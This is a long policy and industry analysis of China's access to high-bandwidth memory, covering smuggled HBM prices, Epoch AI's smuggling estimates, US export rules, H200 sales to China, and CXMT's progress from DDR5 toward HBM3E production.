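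The values at $15 per GB are close to the "several hundred dollars" that the broker remembered from a year earlier, so smuggled HBM3E may have carried only a small premium in late 2025, when Huawei still had plenty of stockpiled memory. The price jump since then suggests that smugglers are bringing in far less than Chinese buyers want, though this is a rough conclusion based on one broker's quote. The higher price also gives smugglers a reason to tolerate heavy losses. If a stack costs $500 and half of them break, each usable one costs only $1,000 before packaging, transport and labour.

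The price is close to prohibitive for Huawei. The four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost $16,000, and Epoch AI assumes the whole accelerator sells for about $20,000. This may be one reason Huawei wants customers to find their own memory.

### Salvage from used accelerators

China also has many used and smuggled Nvidia accelerators that contain HBM. Reports on the grey market mostly describe people repairing and reusing them, though workshops could in principle break them up for their memory. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips end up* says Reuters found about a dozen small companies, mainly in Shenzhen, that repair banned Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. Tom's Hardware describes second-hand H100s going back to work in Chinese data centres. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) comes closest to describing memory salvage. It found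 repair shops taking valuable silicon parts from dead circuit boards, but does not establish a trade in recovered HBM.

This is because a server sells for far more than the HBM in it would. A B300 server normally has eight accelerators with eight HBM stacks each. At $4,000 a stack, its 64 stacks would be worth $256,000, less than 8% of the $3.4 million a seller might get for the server.

Older servers are cheaper, but they are still worth more intact than stripped for their HBM. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. If such a server has eight accelerators with five stacks each, a workshop would need to sell each stack for $2,050 to recover that price, even if it damaged none. The A100 uses HBM2 or HBM2E, which should sell for much less than HBM3E.

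Broken accelerators are a more plausible source of HBM, because they have little other value. But Notebookcheck reports that heavily used accelerators typically last two to five years and lists HBM among the parts affected, so the memory itself may have failed.

Removing a good stack is also difficult. Thousands of tiny joints hold it to the interposer, and heat can warp or crack the thin dies. The stack then has to bond cleanly to a new interposer and keep working for years. One stack with hidden damage can ruin a whole accelerator. If 95% of recovered stacks work and failures are independent, all eight stacks will work in only 66% of Ascend 910Cs, before any other packaging losses.

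The salvaged memory would also often be unsuitable, because stacks from the A100 and H100 hold at most 16 GB, too little for the 950DT. Newer Nvidia accelerators have stacks with enough capacity, but they are worth far more intact. Salvage is therefore probably a minor source of HBM for Huawei's newest chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue reports of CoAsia and Faraday. It treats any revenue above the companies' normal level as sales of smuggled HBM and divides it by a price of $15 per GB. It assumes that 80% of the memory goes to Huawei, in line with Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production. On this estimate, Huawei would get enough smuggled HBM in 2026 for about 80,000 of the 96 GB version of its Ascend 950DT chip.

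Working backwards shows roughly how much trade this implies, if Epoch AI applies the same 80% packaging yield that it uses for the stockpile:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Memory in working accelerators: 80,000 × 96 GB | 7.7 million GB |
| Memory Huawei needs, including failed packages: 7.7 ÷ 0.8 | 9.6 million GB |
| Total smuggled to China: 9.6 ÷ 0.8 | 12 million GB |
| Number of 24 GB stacks | 500,000 |
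| Excess revenue at $15 per GB | $180 million |

That is about 4% of the number of stacks in the 2024 stockpile. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that smuggled HBM let Huawei keep enough of its stockpile to make 150,000 more 910Cs. By the same arithmetic, that is 30 million GB, or $450 million of excess revenue. Epoch AI's estimates therefore imply that smuggling fell by more than half in 2026 but did not stop.

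Epoch AI calls its estimate "highly speculative" and says to treat it as a scenario. The estimate rests on analysts' suspicion that the revenue spikes came from restricted HBM, which neither company's accounts can confirm. Higher memory prices can also raise a distributor's revenue, and prices have risen a lot since late 2025. Faraday has a chip-design business too, so revenue from a large design contract could be mistaken for revenue from smuggled HBM.

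The estimate depends just as much on the assumed price. If the distributors charged $30 per GB, the same revenue would represent half as much memory, or enough for 40,000 accelerators. The street price in Shenzhen is higher still, but it includes the margins of everyone further down the chain, so it is the wrong price to use for the distributors' sales.

The type of memory is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled stacks were HBM3 or HBM3E in both years, but SemiAnalysis reported that CoAsia and Faraday were shipping HBM2E, which could still go into the 910C but would be useless for the 950DT. The estimate also leaves out any HBM that moves through companies other than CoAsia and Faraday, which may include the trade The Information described. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower than 80,000.

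### Enforcement and proposals

Most public US enforcement has concerned finished accelerators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes a group that allegedly labelled Nvidia-type graphics processors as generic computer parts and shipped or tried to ship them to China and Hong Kong. One defendant allegedly agreed to tell inspectors not to say the goods were going to China.

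On November 23, 2026, BIS added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). These were its first additions of the year. BIS cited a high risk that the companies would divert advanced computing items, but gave no examples, so it is unclear whether HBM was involved.

South Korea has prosecuted related offences. Its customs service uncovered a company that smuggled 53,000 American-made chips, none of them HBM, to China between 2020 and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*. Prosecutors also indicted a former SK Hynix engineer for allegedly trying to pass HBM packaging technology to Huawei's chip-design arm, Notebookcheck reported. That technology could help China make HBM, but it would not supply Huawei with Korean-made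 stacks.

The CoAsia and Faraday case is the obvious test for Taiwan. In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula were still urging BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules, which suggests that no government had publicly penalised anyone over the case by then.

Grunewald and Akula also want BIS to issue "red flag" guidance warning chipmakers, packaging firms and other suppliers about orders for HBM in packages that would be easy to take apart. This would cost BIS little and make it harder for a supplier to claim it didn't know. Suppliers can often tell from the order itself that something is wrong, because a company with a very weak processor has little reason to buy some of the world's most expensive memory. Samsung and SK Hynix should be able to spot such customers when HBM is this scarce.

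Samsung and SK Hynix have a reason to look into how their HBM reaches China. 한 notes that after TSMC's chips were found in a Huawei product in 2024, the United States investigated TSMC and ordered it to stop exporting AI chips to China. Korean HBM in new Chinese accelerators could bring the same scrutiny to Samsung and SK Hynix, even if neither sold to China directly.

Rewards for whistleblowers, as in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, could work well here. The trade needs a chip designer, a packaging firm and several intermediaries, so quite a few people must know about each shipment. Grunewald and Akula want large rewards and anonymous reporting. They also support the president's request for a BIS budget of $303 million, a 60% increase, because tips help little unless the bureau has the staff to follow them up.

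Better enforcement would not remove the exclusion. Until BIS clearly defines when processing is a package's dominant function, it will have to argue over individual packages after they have left for China.

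## HBM inside Nvidia chips sold legally to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded HBM packaged with a processor from its December 2024 restriction, so Nvidia has been able to ship memory into China that Samsung could not sell there on its own. In early 2025, Samsung could sell HBM3 stacks to Nvidia, which put six of them in each H20 and exported the finished accelerator to China without a licence. The controls on finished accelerators were based on computing power and did not cover memory.

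The exclusion makes sense if the aim is to slow Chinese chip production, because Huawei can't use the memory in an Nvidia package unless someone removes it, which is rarely profitable. It makes less sense if the aim is to limit China's AI computing as a whole, because a Chinese company that runs language models benefits from the memory no matter who made the chip.

### Why the H20 kept its memory

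Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the limits that BIS set in October 2023. The chip peaks at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368. One of the limits begins at 2,400. The H20 has about 85% less computing power than the H200, a chip of the same generation with a TPP of 15,832, but Nvidia had no legal reason to reduce the memory. Patel and colleagues note that the H20 has more memory than the banned H100.

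The table compares the H20 and H200 with Huawei's chips. The last two columns use the earlier example of a model with 70 GB of weights and a 1 GB cache per user.

| Chip | HBM type | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ceiling for one user (tokens/s) | Ceiling with memory full (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | HBM3 | 96 | 4.0 | 57 | 1,080 |
| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 141 | 4.8 | 69 | 2,420 |
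| Ascend 910C | Mostly HBM2E | 128 | 3.2 | 46 | 1,450 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei's own (planned) | 144 | 4.0 | 57 | 2,060 |

For a single user, the H20 can write an answer almost as fast as the H200 and faster than the 910C. It falls behind when it serves many users, because its 96 GB of memory has room for only 26 of them once the model's weights are loaded. It is also slow at arithmetic, so reading a 2,000-token prompt would take it nearly a second, compared with 0.14 seconds for the H200. These figures are hardware limits and don't account for software, which favours Nvidia.

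### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its bandwidth to other chips. Washington was now restricting finished accelerators partly because of their memory.

Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the restriction lasted about three months before the administration assured Nvidia it could resume shipments. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks, saying the United States had to allow the sales to restart the supply of Chinese rare earths and magnets.

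Beijing then pressed China's large technology companies not to buy the H20. Patel and colleagues did not think demand had really fallen. In September 2025 they predicted that Beijing would relent once Huawei ran out of HBM, and suggested that it might be holding out for a better chip. On December 8, President Trump said Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. His offer followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so Beijing's pressure was at most one cause. Beijing has since relented only a little.

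The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Besides keeping the chip under the rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, an exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or take foundry capacity from chips for them.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to US customers.
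- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must not be a military user, and it must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

The exporter also has to state how much memory is in the package, and the laboratory checks the figure, but BIS set no maximum. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as another eligible chip, has 256 GB of HBM3E, 80% more than the H200. BIS also set no separate test for HBM supply, although HBM was already scarce.

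The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. Trump imposed a 25% duty on such imports on January 14, which gave the government its share of the sales. The tariff text, reproduced by the logistics company GOMSA (2026), defines the covered chips partly by a total DRAM bandwidth above 4,500 GB/s, which includes the H200 at 4,800 GB/s.

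### Licences and deliveries in 2026

Washington approved many more chips than China received. By May it had cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them but lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

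Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was withholding import approval. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report from November 6, cites two people as saying that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favor Chinese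 chips for running them. Meanwhile, Kessler had been pressing BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended October 25. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. Kress added that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

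Congress may soon add its own limits. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bills would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The H200 would remain available case by case. The MATCH Act, another of the bills, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from ASML and Tokyo Electron, which matters more to CXMT than to Nvidia's customers.

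### How much memory reached China

The 13 million stacks that Chinese companies bought before the HBM rule hold 208 million GB, at 16 GB each. About 1.5 million H200s would carry the same amount. This comparison slightly understates the value of the H200s, because their memory arrives in working chips. If a fifth of Huawei's packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes, only 166 million GB of the stockpile would end up in working accelerators, about the same amount as in 1.2 million H200s.

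Deliveries have been far smaller. Nvidia does not publish the H200's price, but at an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 of them. The table compares this estimate with the other reported figures.

| Measure | H200s | Memory (million GB) | Share of the 2024 stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Tencent deliveries by August | 20,000 | 2.8 | 1% |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, at $30,000 per chip | 80,000 | 11.3 | 5% |
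| Upper end of Beijing's reported approvals | 200,000 | 28.2 | 14% |
| Reported inventory in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 84.6 | 41% |
| Ten US licences for 100,000 chips each | 1,000,000 | 141 | 68% |

The 5% is the best available estimate of licensed sales, but some of those chips may still be in Hong Kong. The licensed chips contain about as much memory as smugglers brought into China in 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate implies was 12 million GB. The H20s that Nvidia sold before April 2025 would add to the total.

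The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported revenue, which is the firmer evidence. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported. Kessler had described exports as minimal in July, so earlier quarters can't explain much of the gap. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, some may have arrived through other channels, or the two sources may have overstated the number.

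### Whether the sales weaken demand for Huawei's chips

Supporters of the sales hope that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's chips won't want Huawei's. Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release. Huang, whose company also gains from the policy, argues that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported.

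Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price above $35 billion.

But demand for Nvidia's chips hurts Huawei only if Huawei loses sales. When computing power is this scarce, a company that can't get enough H200s will probably buy Ascends as well, and Huawei can sell most of what it makes. H200 sales would do more damage if Huawei had unsold chips.

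Beijing can also decide how much competition Huawei faces. Within days of Trump's announcement in December 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By reserving H200s for training, Beijing protects Huawei's market for chips that run models, which will probably be larger than the training market in the long run.

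Supporters could reply that developers who train on Nvidia's chips will stay with Nvidia's software. Patel and colleagues reject the idea that a model has to run on the type of chip that trained it, noting that the American AI developer Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon for its Claude models. Switching still takes engineering work, so some of the advantage may last, but Beijing's plan assumes that Chinese companies can make the switch.

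### Whether the sales relieve the HBM shortage

Critics think the sales give China the benefit of foreign HBM while it learns to make its own. Patel and colleagues wrote that selling chips to China would only "bail them out until domestic production ramps". China wanted self-sufficiency in chips before the US controls began, so they expect it to keep pursuing that goal even if it can buy from Nvidia. They also noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had served its R1 model slowly to save computing power, which suggests that Chinese developers could use more chips immediately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in restricting these sales.

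Grunewald and Akula write that the H200 gives Chinese companies considerably more memory bandwidth than domestic alternatives, with no need to import separate HBM stacks. So far, H200 sales have eased China's HBM shortage only slightly, mostly because of Beijing's restrictions, but the effect could grow quickly. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they hold almost twice as much memory as Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left in its stockpile at the start of 2026.

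Legal sales of Nvidia chips containing HBM help Chinese companies that use AI chips, but Huawei still can't get the HBM stacks it needs to make its own. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to loosen the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, around the time Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20. Beijing apparently wanted memory for Chinese accelerators more than it wanted Nvidia's accelerators.

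Both sides could be right, because an H200 might take a sale from Huawei and also give ByteDance memory it could not otherwise get. Whether such a sale is worthwhile for the United States depends on whether it cares more about holding back Huawei or limiting China's total computing power.

To balance these aims, Patel and colleagues proposed that the United States offer a better chip only once China can make large numbers of something competitive with the H20E, a version of the H20 with more memory. By that standard, Trump approved the H200 too early, because the 910C had less bandwidth than even the ordinary H20 and Huawei had not yet released the 950DT. Grunewald and Akula would also tie the limits to what China can make in quantity, but they think H200 sales could work against Huawei if the United States keeps strong controls on loose HBM. Without those controls, Huawei could get the memory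 to make more and better chips, and Chinese companies would have less reason to choose Nvidia's.

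## CXMT's path from DDR5 to HBM

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker and supplies memory for flagship phones, but it makes only a little HBM. Only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E chips were usable in October 2026, according to two people cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM on the same equipment, and the memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM so profitable that CXMT has had little commercial reason to move wafers to HBM.

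### From DDR5 to LPDDR6

DDR5, LPDDR5 and LPDDR6 are standards for how a memory chip exchanges data with a processor. DDR5 is for computers and servers, while LPDDR5 and LPDDR6 are mostly for phones. The standards don't specify how small the memory cells must be, so CXMT can adopt a new one without a new manufacturing process. Its LPDDR6 chips therefore don't prove that it has caught up in manufacturing.

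Cell size depends on the manufacturing process. The market leaders call their successive sub-20-nanometre processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, though Micron writes the last three as 1α, 1β and 1γ. Wang and colleagues match CXMT's recent generations to these names.

| CXMT process | Nominal size | Rough equivalent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 19 nm (CXMT's label) | 1x | In production since 2019 |
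| G3 | 18 nm | 1x | Older process |
| G4 | 16 nm | 1z | Probably most of CXMT's output |
| G5 | Not public | 1a | In mass production, according to CXMT |
| G6 | Not public | Unclear | Engineering samples verified, according to CXMT |

CXMT is inconsistent about whether it counts a second process generation. Its chairman, Zhu Yiming, listed only the first, third and fourth generations for investors in July 2026, as 钛媒体 reported in *长鑫科技：2023年至2025年主要DRAM产品销量的年均复合增长率高达83.98%*. The half-year report counts all four, according to 张 (2026), *长鑫科技业绩说明会回应国产光刻机、与苹果合作进展*. The 18-nanometre process that TechPowerUp calls the second generation is probably the one TechInsights calls G3.

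CXMT announced mass production of LPDDR6 on August 29, 2026, with a Xiaomi folding phone as the first product to use it. Two months later it told investors that G5 was also in mass production, according to *长鑫科技业绩会回应新工艺、长期供货协议、业绩预期等问题* (张, 2026). The company gave no yields or volumes for either.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

The leading DRAM makers print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. CXMT can't buy EUV machines and has to use immersion scanners, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. These scanners can't print repeating lines closer together than about 76 nanometres in a single exposure. The two sets of wires in a G4 cell have spacings of 41.7 and 47.9 nanometres, so CXMT needs a way to make lines closer together than a single exposure allows.

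The usual method is multipatterning. In its self-aligned double form, a factory:

1. prints lines at twice the spacing it wants, in a temporary layer
2. coats them with a thin film
3. etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of each line
4. removes the original lines, so that two thin walls of film stand where each line was
5. uses the walls as a mask to etch the wafer.

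This halves the smallest possible spacing to about 38 nanometres, which is enough for both sets of wires in G4. Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the walls, a process called self-aligned quadruple patterning, halves it again to about 19 nanometres. If G4's 16-nanometre label is the true half-pitch of its tightest layer, the lines in that layer are 32 nanometres apart and need quadruple patterning.

Each doubling adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement steps. The factory usually also needs another exposure to cut the long lines into separate pieces. Each added step can damage chips. If multipatterning added 100 steps and each ruined 0.1% of the chips, together they would destroy almost 10% of output. Small errors in the film's thickness also make the gaps between lines uneven, which can weaken or disconnect some cells.

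Throughput also falls, because a scanner that exposes a layer three times finishes a third as many wafers for that layer. To maintain output, CXMT needs more scanners, etchers and deposition tools than a rival with EUV, so its expansion is more sensitive to controls on that equipment.

Quadruple patterning can still take CXMT further. According to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, Micron used it to avoid EUV up to its 1β process, and even 1γ uses EUV for only one layer. ChinaTalk thinks CXMT can probably reach 1β too, one generation after G5, but would find 1γ extremely difficult. Micron also had free access to the best equipment and decades of experience, so CXMT's yields could be much worse.

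CXMT's DDR5 results are respectable by comparison. Wccftech's *China CXMT ships out pivotal HBM3 samples to Huawei* gives a claimed yield of around 80%. Wang and colleagues say a mature process of this class yields 85% to 90%, and they suspect that CXMT's G4 is still below that. They estimate that CXMT spends over 30% more than the three leaders to make each bit of DDR5.

### A denser cell as an alternative to finer lines

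CXMT is also trying to fit more cells into the same area without printing finer lines. Its new cell has an area of 4F² instead of 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. F can therefore be 22% larger for the same cell area (√(6/4) ≈ 1.22), so a 4F² cell at 18 nanometres is about as small as a 6F² cell at 14.7 nanometres.

To save this space, CXMT has to stand each transistor upright, which means redesigning much of the process. At a conference in October 2026, CXMT's president, Cao Kanyu, described the new cell and related work on hybrid bonding, which joins wafers copper to copper. *长鑫科技官宣，重大突破* (赵, 2026) reports that the first product will be a DDR5 server module, due at the end of the year. CXMT later told investors, more cautiously, that it expects to send samples by then and will decide on volume production after customers have tested them.

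Micron's technology chief said the company had studied 4F² for 20 years and saw no viable way to keep shrinking it, Yicai reported. CXMT replied that manufacturers choose differently because their expertise, production lines and patents differ. Micron can buy EUV machines, so it has less need than CXMT for a cell that works with wider lines. The design might suit CXMT even if Micron is right about its long-term limits.

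### What an HBM die needs

An HBM die uses the same kind of memory cell as DDR5 but is larger and harder to make. Some of the extra area goes to TSVs. If each TSV and the clear space around it took up 40 by 40 micrometres, 5,000 of them would occupy 8 square millimetres, or about 9% of an HBM2 die. The die also needs more circuits for moving data. A DDR5 chip has at most 16 data pins, while an HBM stack has 1,024, so its dies need many more internal data lines and more sections that can work at the same time.

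Heat is another problem, because the dies sit on top of one another and close to a hot processor. DRAM cells lose their charge faster as they warm up, and above 85°C a chip typically has to refresh them twice as often. This uses more power, which makes more heat. An HBM die therefore needs cells that leak less and circuits that use less power than a phone or computer requires.

Testing has to be stricter too, since one bad die can ruin a whole stack. If 98% of the dies that pass testing are good, about 85% of 8-high stacks will have no bad dies, but only about 78% of 12-high stacks will. So CXMT has to reject dies that might be good enough for a cheaper product.

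Wang and colleagues estimate that only 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies pass these tests and that 70% of those survive stacking, for an overall yield of about 25%. Die size explains only part of the yield gap between HBM3 and DDR5. At G4's density, a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip takes up about 67 square millimetres. An HBM3 die of the same capacity takes up about 121, judging by the footprint of foreign stacks. In a simple model where defects fall at random, a process that yields 80% at 67 square millimetres would yield 67% at 121. The rest of the drop to 35% would have to come from the stricter requirements or from problems specific to the HBM design.

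### Why HBM yields fewer bits per wafer

CXMT gets less memory from each wafer because its chips are larger and its yield is lower. This rough comparison uses the figures above and ignores partial chips at the wafer's edge.

| | DDR5 | HBM3, 8-high |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a 16-gigabit die (mm²) | 67 | 121 |
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer | 1,055 | 584 |
| Overall yield | 80% | 25% |
| Usable memory per wafer (GB) | 1,690 | 290 |

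By this estimate, a DDR5 wafer provides nearly six times as much memory as an HBM3 wafer. Wang and colleagues give a ratio of more than three on a like-for-like basis, which may assume better HBM yields. If yields were 90% for DDR5 and 70% for HBM3 (the figure Reuters' sources gave for SK Hynix's HBM3E), the ratio in this calculation would be 2.3. Better yields would help CXMT a lot, but an HBM3 wafer would still provide less memory than a DDR5 wafer.

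The penalty also suggests what CXMT would have to charge for HBM3. Park, citing Counterpoint, reports an average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, or about $15 per GB. At that price, a DDR5 wafer would bring in about $26,000. To match that, CXMT would have to sell HBM3 for almost $90 per GB, or about $1,400 for a 16 GB stack, not including the cost of stacking.

Wang and colleagues wrote in June that ordinary DRAM was much more profitable for CXMT than HBM. That may no longer be true, at least for sales to buyers who can't get foreign HBM. A smuggled HBM3E stack cost about $4,000 in November, according to the broker cited by The Information. One of Reuters' sources expects CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products, so customers may be willing to cover the cost of CXMT's poor yields.

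### Targets and results, 2024 to 2026

CXMT started with HBM2, and press reports said it was making that memory in 2024, eight years after Samsung did. According to Reuters, it began developing HBM3E as early as that year. Reported targets for newer generations have since changed several times.

In September 2025, Chen's *CXMT said to target 2026 HBM3E mass production* relayed a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT might start mass-producing HBM3E in 2026. The next month, DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples, made on its 16-nanometre process, to Huawei and its partners. Mass production of HBM3 was to follow in 2026, while Wccftech reported that HBM3E would follow in 2027. DIGITIMES also mentioned claims that CXMT's HBM3 yield was only slightly behind Samsung's, but later reports make those claims hard to believe.

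Early in 2026 the plan still seemed to be on schedule. In *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, Tom's Hardware expected mass production of HBM3 by the end of the year. Newsquawk, citing the Korean newspaper ET News, reported in *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* that CXMT planned 8-high stacks in 2026 and 12-high stacks in 2027.

By April, Korean reports had turned pessimistic, and Tsai summarised them for DIGITIMES in *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited a ZDNet Korea report that HBM3 was still in testing and that CXMT had ordered only enough materials for a sample run. The small order is fairly good evidence that volume production was not about to start, because a factory has to buy the materials in advance. In June, Wang and colleagues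 wrote that CXMT was still struggling to make 8-high HBM3 reliably and might skip that generation for HBM3E.

CXMT apparently did shift its attention. On August 31, The Information reported in *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* that the company was making HBM3E in small quantities. According to The Investor's summary, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were testing it with their processors and could use it in products as early as 2027 if the tests went well. CXMT planned to expand production that year.

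Two months later Reuters wrote that CXMT still expected to begin limited production over "the next two months". The accounts are compatible if the August output was for testing. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called it risk production, in which a factory runs wafers before it has fully proved the product. Reuters' sources said CXMT had sent customers a standard version and one with changes meant to improve yield. In testing, the chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. CXMT may therefore be using the HBM3E name for a product that accelerator designers would have to treat as HBM3.

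Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources. CXMT, T-Head and Cambricon have not confirmed the tests, and CXMT did not respond to Reuters. When HBM came up at an investor briefing on September 7, CXMT's general manager, Zhao Lun, said only that the company would keep improving its products and processes according to its roadmap, as reported in 凤凰网's *长鑫科技回应“与苹果合作”，上半年服务器领域产品贡献增加* (2026). CXMT has been much more open about LPDDR6 and 4F². HBM attracts more attention from US officials, which gives CXMT good reason to say little about it, so its silence is weak evidence either way.

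### How many wafers go to HBM

Reports early in 2026 suggested that CXMT was moving rapidly into HBM. Newsquawk wrote that the company was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. *CXMT to Dedicate 20% of Production to HBM3 in 2026* (2026), a February blog post written with an AI coding tool, gave a figure of about 60,000 wafers a month. That is 20% of a total capacity of 300,000, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

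SemiAnalysis is far more conservative. The figures below are from Wang and colleagues, who based their estimates on CXMT's filings and their own model of the memory market.

| End of year | CXMT's total capacity (wafers a month) | Capacity for HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

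In this forecast, CXMT reaches a 20% share two years later than in the press reports. The filings support the lower numbers, at least for the recent past. DDR and LPDDR made up about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025. The prospectus for its share listing contains no HBM project. TechNews' *記憶體三大原廠鬆口氣？* (2026), citing the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, notes that the prospectus includes no spending on HBM equipment. CXMT could still pay for HBM from other funds.

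The disagreement matters because it affects how many HBM stacks CXMT could make. At the yields in the earlier comparison, a wafer provides enough dies for about 18 working HBM3 stacks of 16 GB. CXMT could therefore make about 550,000 stacks a month with 30,000 wafers, or 1.1 million with 60,000. At the lower rate, it would need about two years to match the 13 million stacks that China bought before the HBM rule.

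Even the 30,000 figure may overstate CXMT's actual HBM output at the end of 2026. It is SemiAnalysis's estimate of the capacity CXMT could use for HBM, published before Reuters reported that production would start on a limited scale. While its HBM yields are poor, CXMT can use idle HBM capacity, except for the TSV equipment, to make ordinary DRAM dies.

Wang and colleagues expect HBM's share to rise mainly because the Chinese government will press for it. If they are right, a forecast of CXMT's HBM output based only on profit would be too low.

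### State money and profits from the shortage

Hefei's investment funds kept CXMT going through nearly a decade of losses. By the end of 2025 it had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan, even after its first annual profit. Hefei's state investors hold 36.79% of the company, according to 金融界's *投资长鑫“账面收益三十多倍”，曹斌：朱一明是当之无愧的“中国存储教父* (2026). The city also helped build a cluster of suppliers around the factory, including a gas plant and two companies that package and test chips.

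CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai on July 27, 2026, and its market value passed 3.28 trillion yuan. The Investor reports that the company raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), almost twice the 29.5 billion yuan planned in its prospectus. The prospectus allocated 20.5 billion yuan to upgrading production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion yuan to research.

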